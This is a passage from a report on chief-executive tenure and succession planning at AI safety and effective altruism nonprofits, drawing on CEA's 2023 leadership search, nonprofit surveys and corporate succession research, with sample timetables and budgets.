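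| MIRI | Malo Bourgon | Began June 2023 | No | Still in post |
| Redwood Research | Nathaniel Thomas | In post in 2021 | Not known | Chair of the board |
| METR | Emma Abele | Part of 2024 | Not known | Adviser and board member |
| Center for AI Policy | Jason Green-Lowe | Ended 2025 | Not known | Organisation closed |
| CSET | Dewey Murdick | Ended September 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| CSET | Helen Toner | Began September 2025 | On the staff from the first year | Still in post |
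| IAPS | Jenny Marron | Began late 2025 | No | Still in post |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Brigit Goebelbecker | Began October 2026 | No | Still in post |

The median length of the nine completed terms is about four years, which is how long Dalton served. Some of the dates are approximate, but moving them by a few months would hardly change the median. Founders and other leaders served for about equally long, with medians of roughly four and a half and four years respectively, but the comparison means little with only four founders and five others.

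Missing leaders affect the median tenure more than imprecise dates do. The table omits CEA's four leaders before Dalton because CEA doesn't give their names or dates. If each served about nine months, including them would lower the median to around three years.

Leaving out current leaders has the opposite effect and makes the median too low, especially in a young field. Suppose eleven founders started work at the beginning of 2021. Five left after three years, and the other six are still there in December 2026. The median completed term is three years, because the six longer terms won't count until they end. The median for all eleven will be nearly six years or more. At Rethink Priorities, for example, Davis had led for exactly as long as Wildeford when Wildeford stepped aside, but the first table includes only Wildeford's term.

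Statisticians usually handle this by treating each current leader's time in the job so far as a minimum. That would require start dates for every current chief executive in the field, including founders at groups that have never changed leaders. These tables mostly cover groups that have changed leaders, so four years is better read as the typical length of completed terms than as a forecast for a new chief executive.

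### Comparison with other nonprofits

The *2025 Snapshot Data Sheet* appears to be the newest survey of nonprofit leaders' tenure, but it covers only 22 associations. Their executive directors had served nearly ten years on average, and about a third had started within the past three years.

The ten-year and four-year figures measure different things. A survey of people currently in a job is more likely to include those who stay a long time. If an organisation had one leader for 16 years and then four leaders for a year each, the average completed term would be four years, but a survey on a random day in those 20 years would have an 80% chance of finding the long-serving leader.

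An older study allows a fairer comparison. Amanda Stewart of North Carolina State University interviewed 40 chief executives of national nonprofits that had changed leaders between 2010 and 2013. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Most CEOs Don't Leave by Choice, Study Says* (2016) reports that their predecessors had served an average of 10.6 years. The nine completed terms in AI safety and effective altruism averaged about six years, or a little over four without Bostrom's.

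Leaders in this field therefore seem to leave sooner, but much of the gap must exist because the organisations are young. ARC is about five years old, so nobody could have led it for ten. A better test will be possible in the 2030s, when more of these groups are old enough to have had a leader for a decade.

At least six of the nine departed leaders in the first table stayed involved with their old organisation as advisers, board members or employees, compared with nearly one in four in Stewart's study. Almost all the successors described here already worked for the organisation, whereas a third of Stewart's new leaders were internal promotions. Small groups doing specialised research have few outsiders to choose from, and former leaders who still care about the problem have few other places to work on it.

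The *2025 CEO Turnover Report* from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job losses, counted 427 chief executive departures in government and nonprofits in 2025, down from 493 in 2024. The firm's *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) counted 242 in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than in the first half of 2025 but more than in any other industry. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show whether a nonprofit's chief executive is more likely to leave than a company's.

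The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Really Tough Job* describes a survey in which a third of nonprofit chief executives said they were likely to leave their organisation within two years. If all of them did, and people kept leaving at that rate, half of any group of leaders would be gone in about three and a half years. That is close to the AI safety figure and far below the ten years in the other surveys, so presumably many who say they are likely to leave do not leave that soon.

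### The reasons people give

Most of the information about these departures comes from the organisations themselves, which have strong reasons to describe a leader's exit positively. They want to reassure donors and keep staff, and they may have agreed with the departing leader on what to say. They usually cite a new job, a better use of the leader's talents or the organisation's next stage of growth. These explanations can be true but omit a quarrel with the board.

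In Stewart's study, each departure was described by the successor, who had less need to protect anyone. Only nine of the 40 successors said their predecessor had retired voluntarily, and five said the predecessor had left for another job. Eight predecessors had left because of wrongdoing, two more had lost their jobs for no stated reason, and two had retired against their will. Another five had resigned by mutual agreement with the board, a term that can describe many kinds of departure.

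Even without those five, 12 of the 40 departures, or 30%, involved wrongdoing or were forced. The accounts of the nine departures in the first table mention neither. If the same rate applied to those nine, the chance of finding no such case would be about 4%, though they are not a random sample. It seems more likely that some unflattering reasons went unpublished, or that organisations with the worst departures published nothing, than that small research groups have fewer scandals.

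Exhaustion is probably one of the missing reasons. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) surveyed 380 American nonprofit chief executives in February 2026, and 46% said their own burnout was very much a concern, up from just under 30% a year earlier. Their organisations were about the size of many AI safety groups, with a median of 12 staff and a budget of $2 million. Most provided services directly to people, and many were struggling with government funding cuts and rising demand, so their leaders may well have been under more strain than AI safety leaders. Still, at least one of the AI safety leaders who left "to focus on research" was probably also tired of managing people.

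Bourgon's comments on despair at MIRI and Clifton's on his loss of confidence show that a nonprofit can explain a leadership change honestly. Both departing leaders were staying in some role and had nothing to hide, which made candour easier. A board that had just dismissed someone would have to consider that person's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, so it might have good reason to say very little.

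Closed organisations are even easier to miss than awkward departures. Once a group has shut down, nobody updates its website or announces what its director did next. Grundhoefer and colleagues warn that their survey could not include panel members that had closed since the previous year. The Center for AI Policy is in the second table mainly because its director published a detailed appeal for money before it closed. It lasted little more than two years, and leaders of other failed groups probably had equally short terms. Old grant records and tax returns are a good starting point for a fuller list, because they name defunct organisations and their directors.

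## How does a board find a successor and hand over?

A board needs a short plan for a chief executive who stops work without warning and a longer one for a departure with months of notice. It should write the short plan first, because that takes an afternoon and the board could need it at any time.

### The emergency plan

Max Dalton resigned as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) on 16 February 2023 and wanted to stop immediately. His mental health had been bad for three months, according to CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023). After FTX collapsed in November, a job he had loved became long, unpredictable hours with lawyers, journalists and worried supporters.

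The boards of Effective Ventures would need some time to choose even an interim leader for CEA, so Ben West stepped in as "Transition Coordinator". In a comment under *Transitioning to an advisory role* (Dalton, 2023), West promised to do the minimum needed to keep CEA running and to start a search. He wrote that if all went well, nobody should notice he was there. Dalton had made this easier by building a leadership team that ran CEA with him as one member. He also stayed on as an adviser and could still answer West's questions. A board can't count on that help if its leader is in hospital or has just been forced out after a dispute with the board.

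The main thing to settle in advance is who takes charge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Without a Succession Plan, You're Cruisin' for a Bruisin'* says this is sometimes the board chair and sometimes another senior executive. A senior employee is usually the better choice, because a chair who runs the organisation can no longer supervise whoever is running it. The rest of the plan fits on a page:

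| What has to keep working | What the plan should record |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The stand-in, a second name in case the first is unavailable, and the decisions that still need the board |
| Bank account | Two people besides the chief executive who can approve payments, and their limits |
| Payroll | Who runs it, on what date, and who can do it instead |
| Funders | The contact at each funder, the next deadline, and an employee that contact has already met |
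| Passwords | Who can get into the email, website and accounting systems |
| Confidential agreements | Where the contracts are, and any promises that nobody wrote down |

Bank access should come near the top of the list because adding a new signatory can take weeks, and staff expect to be paid on the usual day. The stand-in should run payroll once while the chief executive is still available to help. Boards can adapt the templates in the Kansas City Fed's *Nonprofit Succession Toolkit*.

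### How many nonprofits have a plan?

Most charities don't have a well-defined succession plan. The newest figures come from Canada, where 13% of charities told the Charity Insights Canada Project, a research group at Carleton University, in 2026 that they had a "well-defined" plan. Another 38% had no formal plan, 21% were working on one, and most of the rest handled succession case by case. The project's *Planning for Tomorrow* reports that these shares have hardly changed since 2023, which suggests that many charities have been working on a plan for years.

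The American figure is higher but older. *Take the 'Suck' out of Succession Planning* (Peterson, 2025) cites a BoardSource survey in which 29% of nonprofits had a written plan or policy. The most recent data BoardSource has published are from 2023, according to *What is Leading with Intent?*, and BoardSource accepted responses to a new survey until the end of August 2026. The gap between the two countries may come partly from the surveys' wording, since a written plan isn't necessarily well defined.

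The Canadian charities' most common reason for not planning was a lack of time and resources (42%). Nearly a third said they were too small to justify a formal plan. A group of eight people may be too small to train a successor over several years, but it is also likely to have only one person who knows how to pay the staff. About half of the charities expected to change leaders within five years.

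### Does planning improve the result?

No study in this report shows that a succession plan makes a nonprofit's handover go better. In *Proactive Succession Planning for Nonprofit Leadership Transitions*, Lawren, Mehta and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on whether it does and answered "YES!", but they found only six suitable articles. These are mostly surveys and case studies, and one is about the skills YMCA chief executives need. Going by the review's descriptions, none of the six compares how similar nonprofits fared with and without a plan.

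The research on companies is better, though most of it is correlational. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) studied changes of chief executive at more than 3,000 American public companies between 1994 and 2010. Only 12.9% of the changes followed a succession plan. Companies with plans were 6.6% less likely to force out their chief executive and 7.1% less likely to appoint an interim one, and their new leaders tended to last longer. The study matched companies on characteristics such as board make-up, but a careful board might both write a plan and handle a departure well, without the plan causing the good result.

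That comparison has another problem. Cvijanović and colleagues counted a company as having a plan only if it had disclosed one at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. A company whose board abandoned its plan in a crisis would count as having none, which makes plans look better than they are.

In *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Francesco Celentano and Antonio Mello estimate that using a succession plan cuts the losses from a change of chief executive by about a third. Their model assumes that plans reduce these losses, so the estimate is better evidence of how large the benefit might be than of whether there is one. Their explanation for why boards avoid planning is more useful to a small nonprofit. Planning takes directors a lot of effort, and the chief executive may see it as a sign that the board wants a replacement.

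The closest thing to an experiment is *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?* (McConnell and Qi, 2022). It used a 2009 change in the US financial regulator's guidance, whose timing no individual board had chosen, and found that disclosing a plan raised the value of some companies. By contrast, *A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* (2025) argues that some boards skip planning because it wouldn't be worthwhile. That could easily be true of a small research group that spends two years preparing a deputy who then leaves for an AI company, but it is hard to see how a one-page emergency plan wouldn't be worthwhile.

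### What must the next leader do?

The board has to decide what the job is before it looks for candidates. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023) left this unusually open. They wanted someone with a compelling strategy, the management experience to carry it out, good judgement and integrity. Candidates could propose closing programmes, concentrating on particular causes or even changing CEA's name. Candidates didn't need to have worked in effective altruism or be wholehearted fans of the movement.

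One reader pointed out that CEA was making two complicated choices at once, a new leader and possibly a new strategy, and asked how the public could comment on changes nobody had proposed yet. Dalton replied that the committee had considered publishing candidates' plans anonymously but that its members disagreed about whether this made sense.

Leaving the strategy open probably attracted better candidates, since few experienced people want to carry out someone else's plan. But a board willing to consider any strategy has no good way to compare a candidate who wants a mass movement with one who wants a small, selective one. The board should at least decide which parts of the mission are fixed and leave the choice of projects to the candidates.

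### The interim leader

The boards made West interim managing director on 4 April 2023, nearly seven weeks after Dalton resigned. The job had no fixed end date. CEA staff had an internal prediction market, which forecast that a new leader would arrive in six months to a year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023). The new leader arrived a little over ten months after West's appointment.

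West thought the permanent leader should be able to commit to at least four years, and he didn't feel able to promise that. An interim leader who doesn't want the permanent job can help with the search without a conflict of interest, and outsiders are less likely to assume that the board has already made its choice. But everyone knows the interim leader will leave soon, so staff may put off difficult decisions until the permanent leader arrives.

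In 2019, by contrast, CEA's interim leader, Dalton, was also a candidate. The board could watch him work for most of a year before appointing him, much as MIRI later tried out Malo Bourgon. Such a trial is far better evidence than an interview, but it is less fair to the other candidates.

### From 400 names to one

The boards gave the 2023 search to a committee of Dalton, Michelle Hutchinson and Claire Zabel, a trustee of the British charity. Their advisers were CEA's head of people operations, a grantmaker from Open Philanthropy, and an executive from outside the movement who had hired and managed hundreds of people.

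Putting Dalton, the departing leader, on the committee was risky. He understood the job and, by his own account, told candidates about its risks and drawbacks so that some could rule themselves out early. But departing leaders may prefer people who resemble them or who will protect their favourite projects. Giving a departing leader one of three seats seems acceptable if they are leaving on good terms and the board makes the final decision. A leader the board dismissed should have no part in the search.

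Dalton (2023), in *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, gave these figures at the end of August, four months after the committee had asked the public for names:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Nominated | More than 400 |
| Approached by the committee | More than 150 |
| Spoken to | About 60 |
| Applied | More than 25 |
| Wrote the start of a strategy for CEA | About 20 |
| Had former colleagues give references by phone | About 15 |
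| Under close examination | Fewer than 5 |

Many nominations were little more than guesses, and one person suggested more than 30 people. The committee didn't invite open applications, because professional recruiters advised that the best candidates were busy and would respond better to a personal approach. It wrote to people even if they would probably say no, and some of them became top candidates. About 10% of those approached had few visible ties to effective altruism, and roughly 15% had led an organisation at least as large as CEA.

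Applicants received background information about CEA and started drafting a strategy for it. The committee paid more attention to their reasoning and writing than to whether it agreed with them, since an outsider could hardly know which programmes were working. According to the boards, the search included dozens of blinded work tests, in which assessors don't know whose answers they are marking. Blinding prevents a well-known name from raising the mark, but it is harder when a strategy reveals its writer's background.

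The committee learned less from one early test than Dalton had hoped, because CEA had tried it out on people with much less experience than the real candidates. A board can avoid this by asking two serving chief executives to take the test first.

Dalton was happiest with the reference calls. Most employers leave these calls until the end, but the committee made them early, after experienced recruiters said they were a quick way to learn a lot. A former colleague can describe how a candidate handled a dismissal or a budget cut, which a strategy document won't show. Opinions vary, so the committee tried to speak to more than one person about each candidate. Early calls are risky for candidates whose employers don't know they are looking, so the committee needs the candidates' permission.

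The committee had also hoped to end with a trial of several weeks. A reader asked how it could attract senior people with a trial that long, since they normally have jobs. Dalton answered that nobody would act as chief executive during the trial, and that candidates who couldn't spare the time could do shorter tasks. For most small groups, asking for two paid days with the staff would be more realistic.

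Dalton found the work more confusing than almost anything he had done before. At one point the committee couldn't decide whom to reject, and it made progress again only when it asked which candidates it was most excited about. It kept about ten people waiting while it examined the favourites. Dalton regretted sending standard emails to some of the best candidates, and wondered whether the committee should have picked about three people at the start and designed the whole process around them.

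### The board's vote

On 28 December 2023 the boards announced they had chosen Zachary Robinson, who already ran Effective Ventures' American charity. The American board made the formal decision, and the British board unanimously encouraged it. Robinson recused himself from the whole process, but the people voting had worked with him for most of a year and knew most outside candidates only through documents and calls.

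One reader welcomed the appointment but worried that Robinson's connections could make it harder for the board to remove him if he turned out to be wrong for the job. Robinson had been a senior employee of Open Philanthropy, CEA's largest funder, and he sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

The search took eight months from the public request for names and ended with someone the boards could have contacted at the start. It was still useful, because the boards learned how he compared with the alternatives and might have found someone better. But CEA had a temporary leader during those months. A board that already knows a strong candidate could reasonably spend three months comparing that person with five or six others, and search more widely only if it still had doubts.

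### Hiring a search firm

For its 2026 search, the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised the role with a salary and hired a firm, SCHC Advisors, to read the applications and screen out generic ones. Candidates then presented their vision for the foundation in separate interviews with several trustees, and finally met the whole board. Applications closed on 27 April, and the foundation announced Brigit Goebelbecker's appointment on 8 September, just over four months later.

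The Cooperative AI Foundation called Goebelbecker its first CEO, but it had previously advertised for a managing director at £80,000–100,000 (*Managing Director*), so someone may already have done the job under that title. She had mainly worked in strategy and in building organisations, including a nonprofit that she co-founded and chaired. Lewis Hammond remains research director, so the foundation didn't need its chief executive to be its leading scientist too. It is too early to judge the choice.

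CEA's committee did not use a search firm, and a reader asked why people who had rarely hired a chief executive were running such an important search. One of the committee's advisers replied that outside experts had often been unhelpful or even harmful because they misunderstood what the organisation valued. Human resources consultants, for example, tended to assume that it was in conflict with its staff. The reader answered that a good consultant can learn a client's values, and that organisations which never work with outsiders will never get better at it, and the adviser partly agreed.

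The reader seems right about the process, and the adviser seems right about the people. A recruiter may not know who would be good at running an AI safety group, but knows how to conduct a reference call and keep a busy candidate interested. A board can pay a recruiter for a few days of advice without handing over the whole search.

### A job nobody suitable would take

Robinson's move to CEA left Effective Ventures needing a new chief executive for its American charity. After a long search, it found nobody who both understood the charity's peculiar problems well enough and had enough operations experience. So Robinson kept the title and handed many of the duties to Rob Gledhill, who ran the British charity.

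Robinson gave several reasons why such jobs were hard to fill. The charity was closing, so the job offered no security. Its leader would face public criticism and often couldn't reply, because the facts were confidential. Candidates couldn't see legally privileged information before accepting, so they didn't know what the job would involve. Many people who had held senior posts there found them extremely stressful. He suggested that the effective altruism community do more to celebrate people who take on leadership, while still offering constructive criticism.

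A healthy research group would have fewer of these problems, but public criticism and stress are common. Boards can address most of them. A payment for staying until the closure is complete would make up for some of the lost security, and insurance would cover some of the legal risk. The chair can also help the chief executive answer critics. These measures would not have given an outsider Robinson's knowledge of the FTX settlement.

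Because the search failed, one person led both CEA and the charity that CEA was preparing to leave. Robinson said he disclosed conflicts to the board and would withdraw from matters such as the terms of CEA's departure. He said he would have preferred it if different people had held the two jobs.

### Overlap and introductions to funders

Robinson started at CEA in mid-February 2024, about seven weeks after the announcement and a year after Dalton resigned. A year is close to normal. One study that Lawren and colleagues reviewed found that leadership changes at American nonprofits took more than eleven months on average.

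An overlap between the departing and new leaders is useful for passing on things that are hard to write down, such as which partner needs a phone call before any bad news. It should be short, because staff with two leaders will take a question to whichever one they expect to say yes. A month is usually enough, with a fixed date when the new leader starts making all the decisions. Before that date, the departing leader can explain old decisions but shouldn't start anything new.

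The successor should meet funders early. The Chronicle of Philanthropy warns that donors often leave or pause their giving when a new director starts. As soon as the contract is signed, the departing leader can introduce the successor to each main funder in a joint call, starting with the funder whose next decision is due soonest. The successor should then hold a second call alone, since the funder doesn't yet have to rely on the successor while the departing leader is present. CEA could skip this step with its largest funder, because Robinson used to work for that funder.

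In *Building sustainable momentum*, Robinson and CEA's chief of staff reported that participation in CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. The fall began before Robinson arrived, and CEA had also changed its strategy by 2025, so the figures can't show how much the handover mattered.

### What should the former leader do?

A departing leader can join the board, take another job in the organisation or leave altogether. Nora Ammann joined the board of PIBBSS, Peter Wildeford stayed at Rethink Priorities to work on AI, and the chief executive of Giving What We Can chose to leave. *Stepping down from GWWC* describes the chief executive's bereavements, first child and choice between redoubling the effort for another three to five years and passing the job on. Giving What We Can had just finished separating from Effective Ventures, which made it a good time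 to leave.

If the former leader joins the board, their knowledge stays available, but they also get a vote on whether the successor keeps the job. Suppose the new chief executive cancels a project that the old one started, and the project's manager complains to the old one. Without a board seat, the former leader could only sympathise, but with one they could help to dismiss the successor. Staff and the successor will quickly realise this, and the successor may avoid cancelling such projects.

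There is some evidence that this happens in companies. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the former ceo stays on as board chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive at high-technology firms. When the old chief executive became chair, the new one made fewer strategic changes. Lab Manager's *Keeping Departing CEO as Board Chair Holds Greater Risk than Reward* reports that large improvements in performance were also less likely, but steep declines were just as common. So the arrangement didn't provide the safety boards usually hope for. An ordinary board member has less power than a chair, so the effect at PIBBSS should be weaker.

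A former leader who stays as an employee has no board vote, but they report to someone they used to manage, and many of the staff may still be loyal to them. This works best if the new job is clearly separate from the new leader's, as a research post can be. If the former leader leaves completely, it is obvious who is in charge, but the organisation loses their knowledge of past decisions, such as why it promised something to a partner three years ago.

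Dalton's arrangement avoids most of these problems. He advised CEA for about ten months, helped find his successor, and then took a break while remaining available for questions. For most groups, a few paid days of advice over three to six months would be enough. If the board wants a former leader to join, it could wait a year and then ask the new chief executive privately whether that is a good idea.

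### A timetable with nine months' notice

Suppose a research group has 25 staff and spends $5 million a year. On 1 January its chief executive tells the board that they will leave on 30 September.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The board appoints a committee, names a stand-in, decides what the next leader must do, and tells staff and the main funders |
| February | The committee publishes an advert and approaches about 50 people |
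| March | It talks to those who are interested and receives about eight applications |
| April | Applicants take a work test, and the committee makes its first reference calls |
| May | Three finalists each spend two paid days with the staff |
| June | The committee makes detailed reference calls, the board votes, and the successor signs a contract |
| July and August | The successor works out their notice elsewhere and joins calls with funders |
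| September | Both leaders work together for a month |

The number of approaches is based on CEA's search, in which about one person applied for every six the committee contacted. The timetable allows five months for the search, from February to June. If it took eight, as CEA's did, the successor would sign at the end of September and arrive in December. The group would then need an interim leader for two months and would lose the overlap between the outgoing and incoming directors. Even without such a delay, the nine-month timetable leaves no time to recover if the preferred candidate declines in June.

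### If the leader leaves tomorrow

If the organisation instead loses its chief executive suddenly on 1 January, the stand-in takes over that day. The chair tells the staff, then calls the main funders before they hear the news from someone else. In the first week, the stand-in checks that payroll will run and looks for grant conditions that name the former leader. During January, the board decides whether the stand-in should become interim leader and postpones large decisions that can wait. The search runs from February to June as before. The successor arrives in September and overlaps with the interim leader for a month.

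The budget below assumes that a chief executive costs $25,000 a month with benefits, and that a search coordinator or a replacement for the interim leader's old job costs $15,000 a month full time. The other figures are also assumptions.

| Cost | Nine months' notice | Leaves tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Half-time search coordinator for five months | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Paid work tests and trial days | $10,000 | $10,000 |
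| Finalists' travel | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Legal advice | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| A month with two chief executives | $25,000 | – |
| Ten days of the former leader's advice | $10,000 | – |
| Extra pay for the interim leader, nine months | – | $45,000 |
| Cover for the interim leader's old job, nine months | – | $135,000 |
| Chief executive's pay saved, eight months | – | −$200,000 |
| **Total** | **$98,500** | **$53,500** |

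A search firm that charged 30% of a $250,000 salary, in place of the coordinator, would raise the planned cost to $136,000.

The sudden departure looks cheaper because the group saves eight months of its chief executive's pay. That saving would shrink if the leader was on paid sick leave or received a settlement. A delayed grant is the larger danger. Suppose one funder pays 60% of the budget, its grant ends in April, and it won't renew until it has met the new leader in September. The group then has to find $1 million for the four months from May to August. If it has worked out its runway, it will know in January whether it can. In the first week, the stand-in should ask for a six-month extension on the existing terms, so that the funder can meet the successor before deciding on a longer grant.
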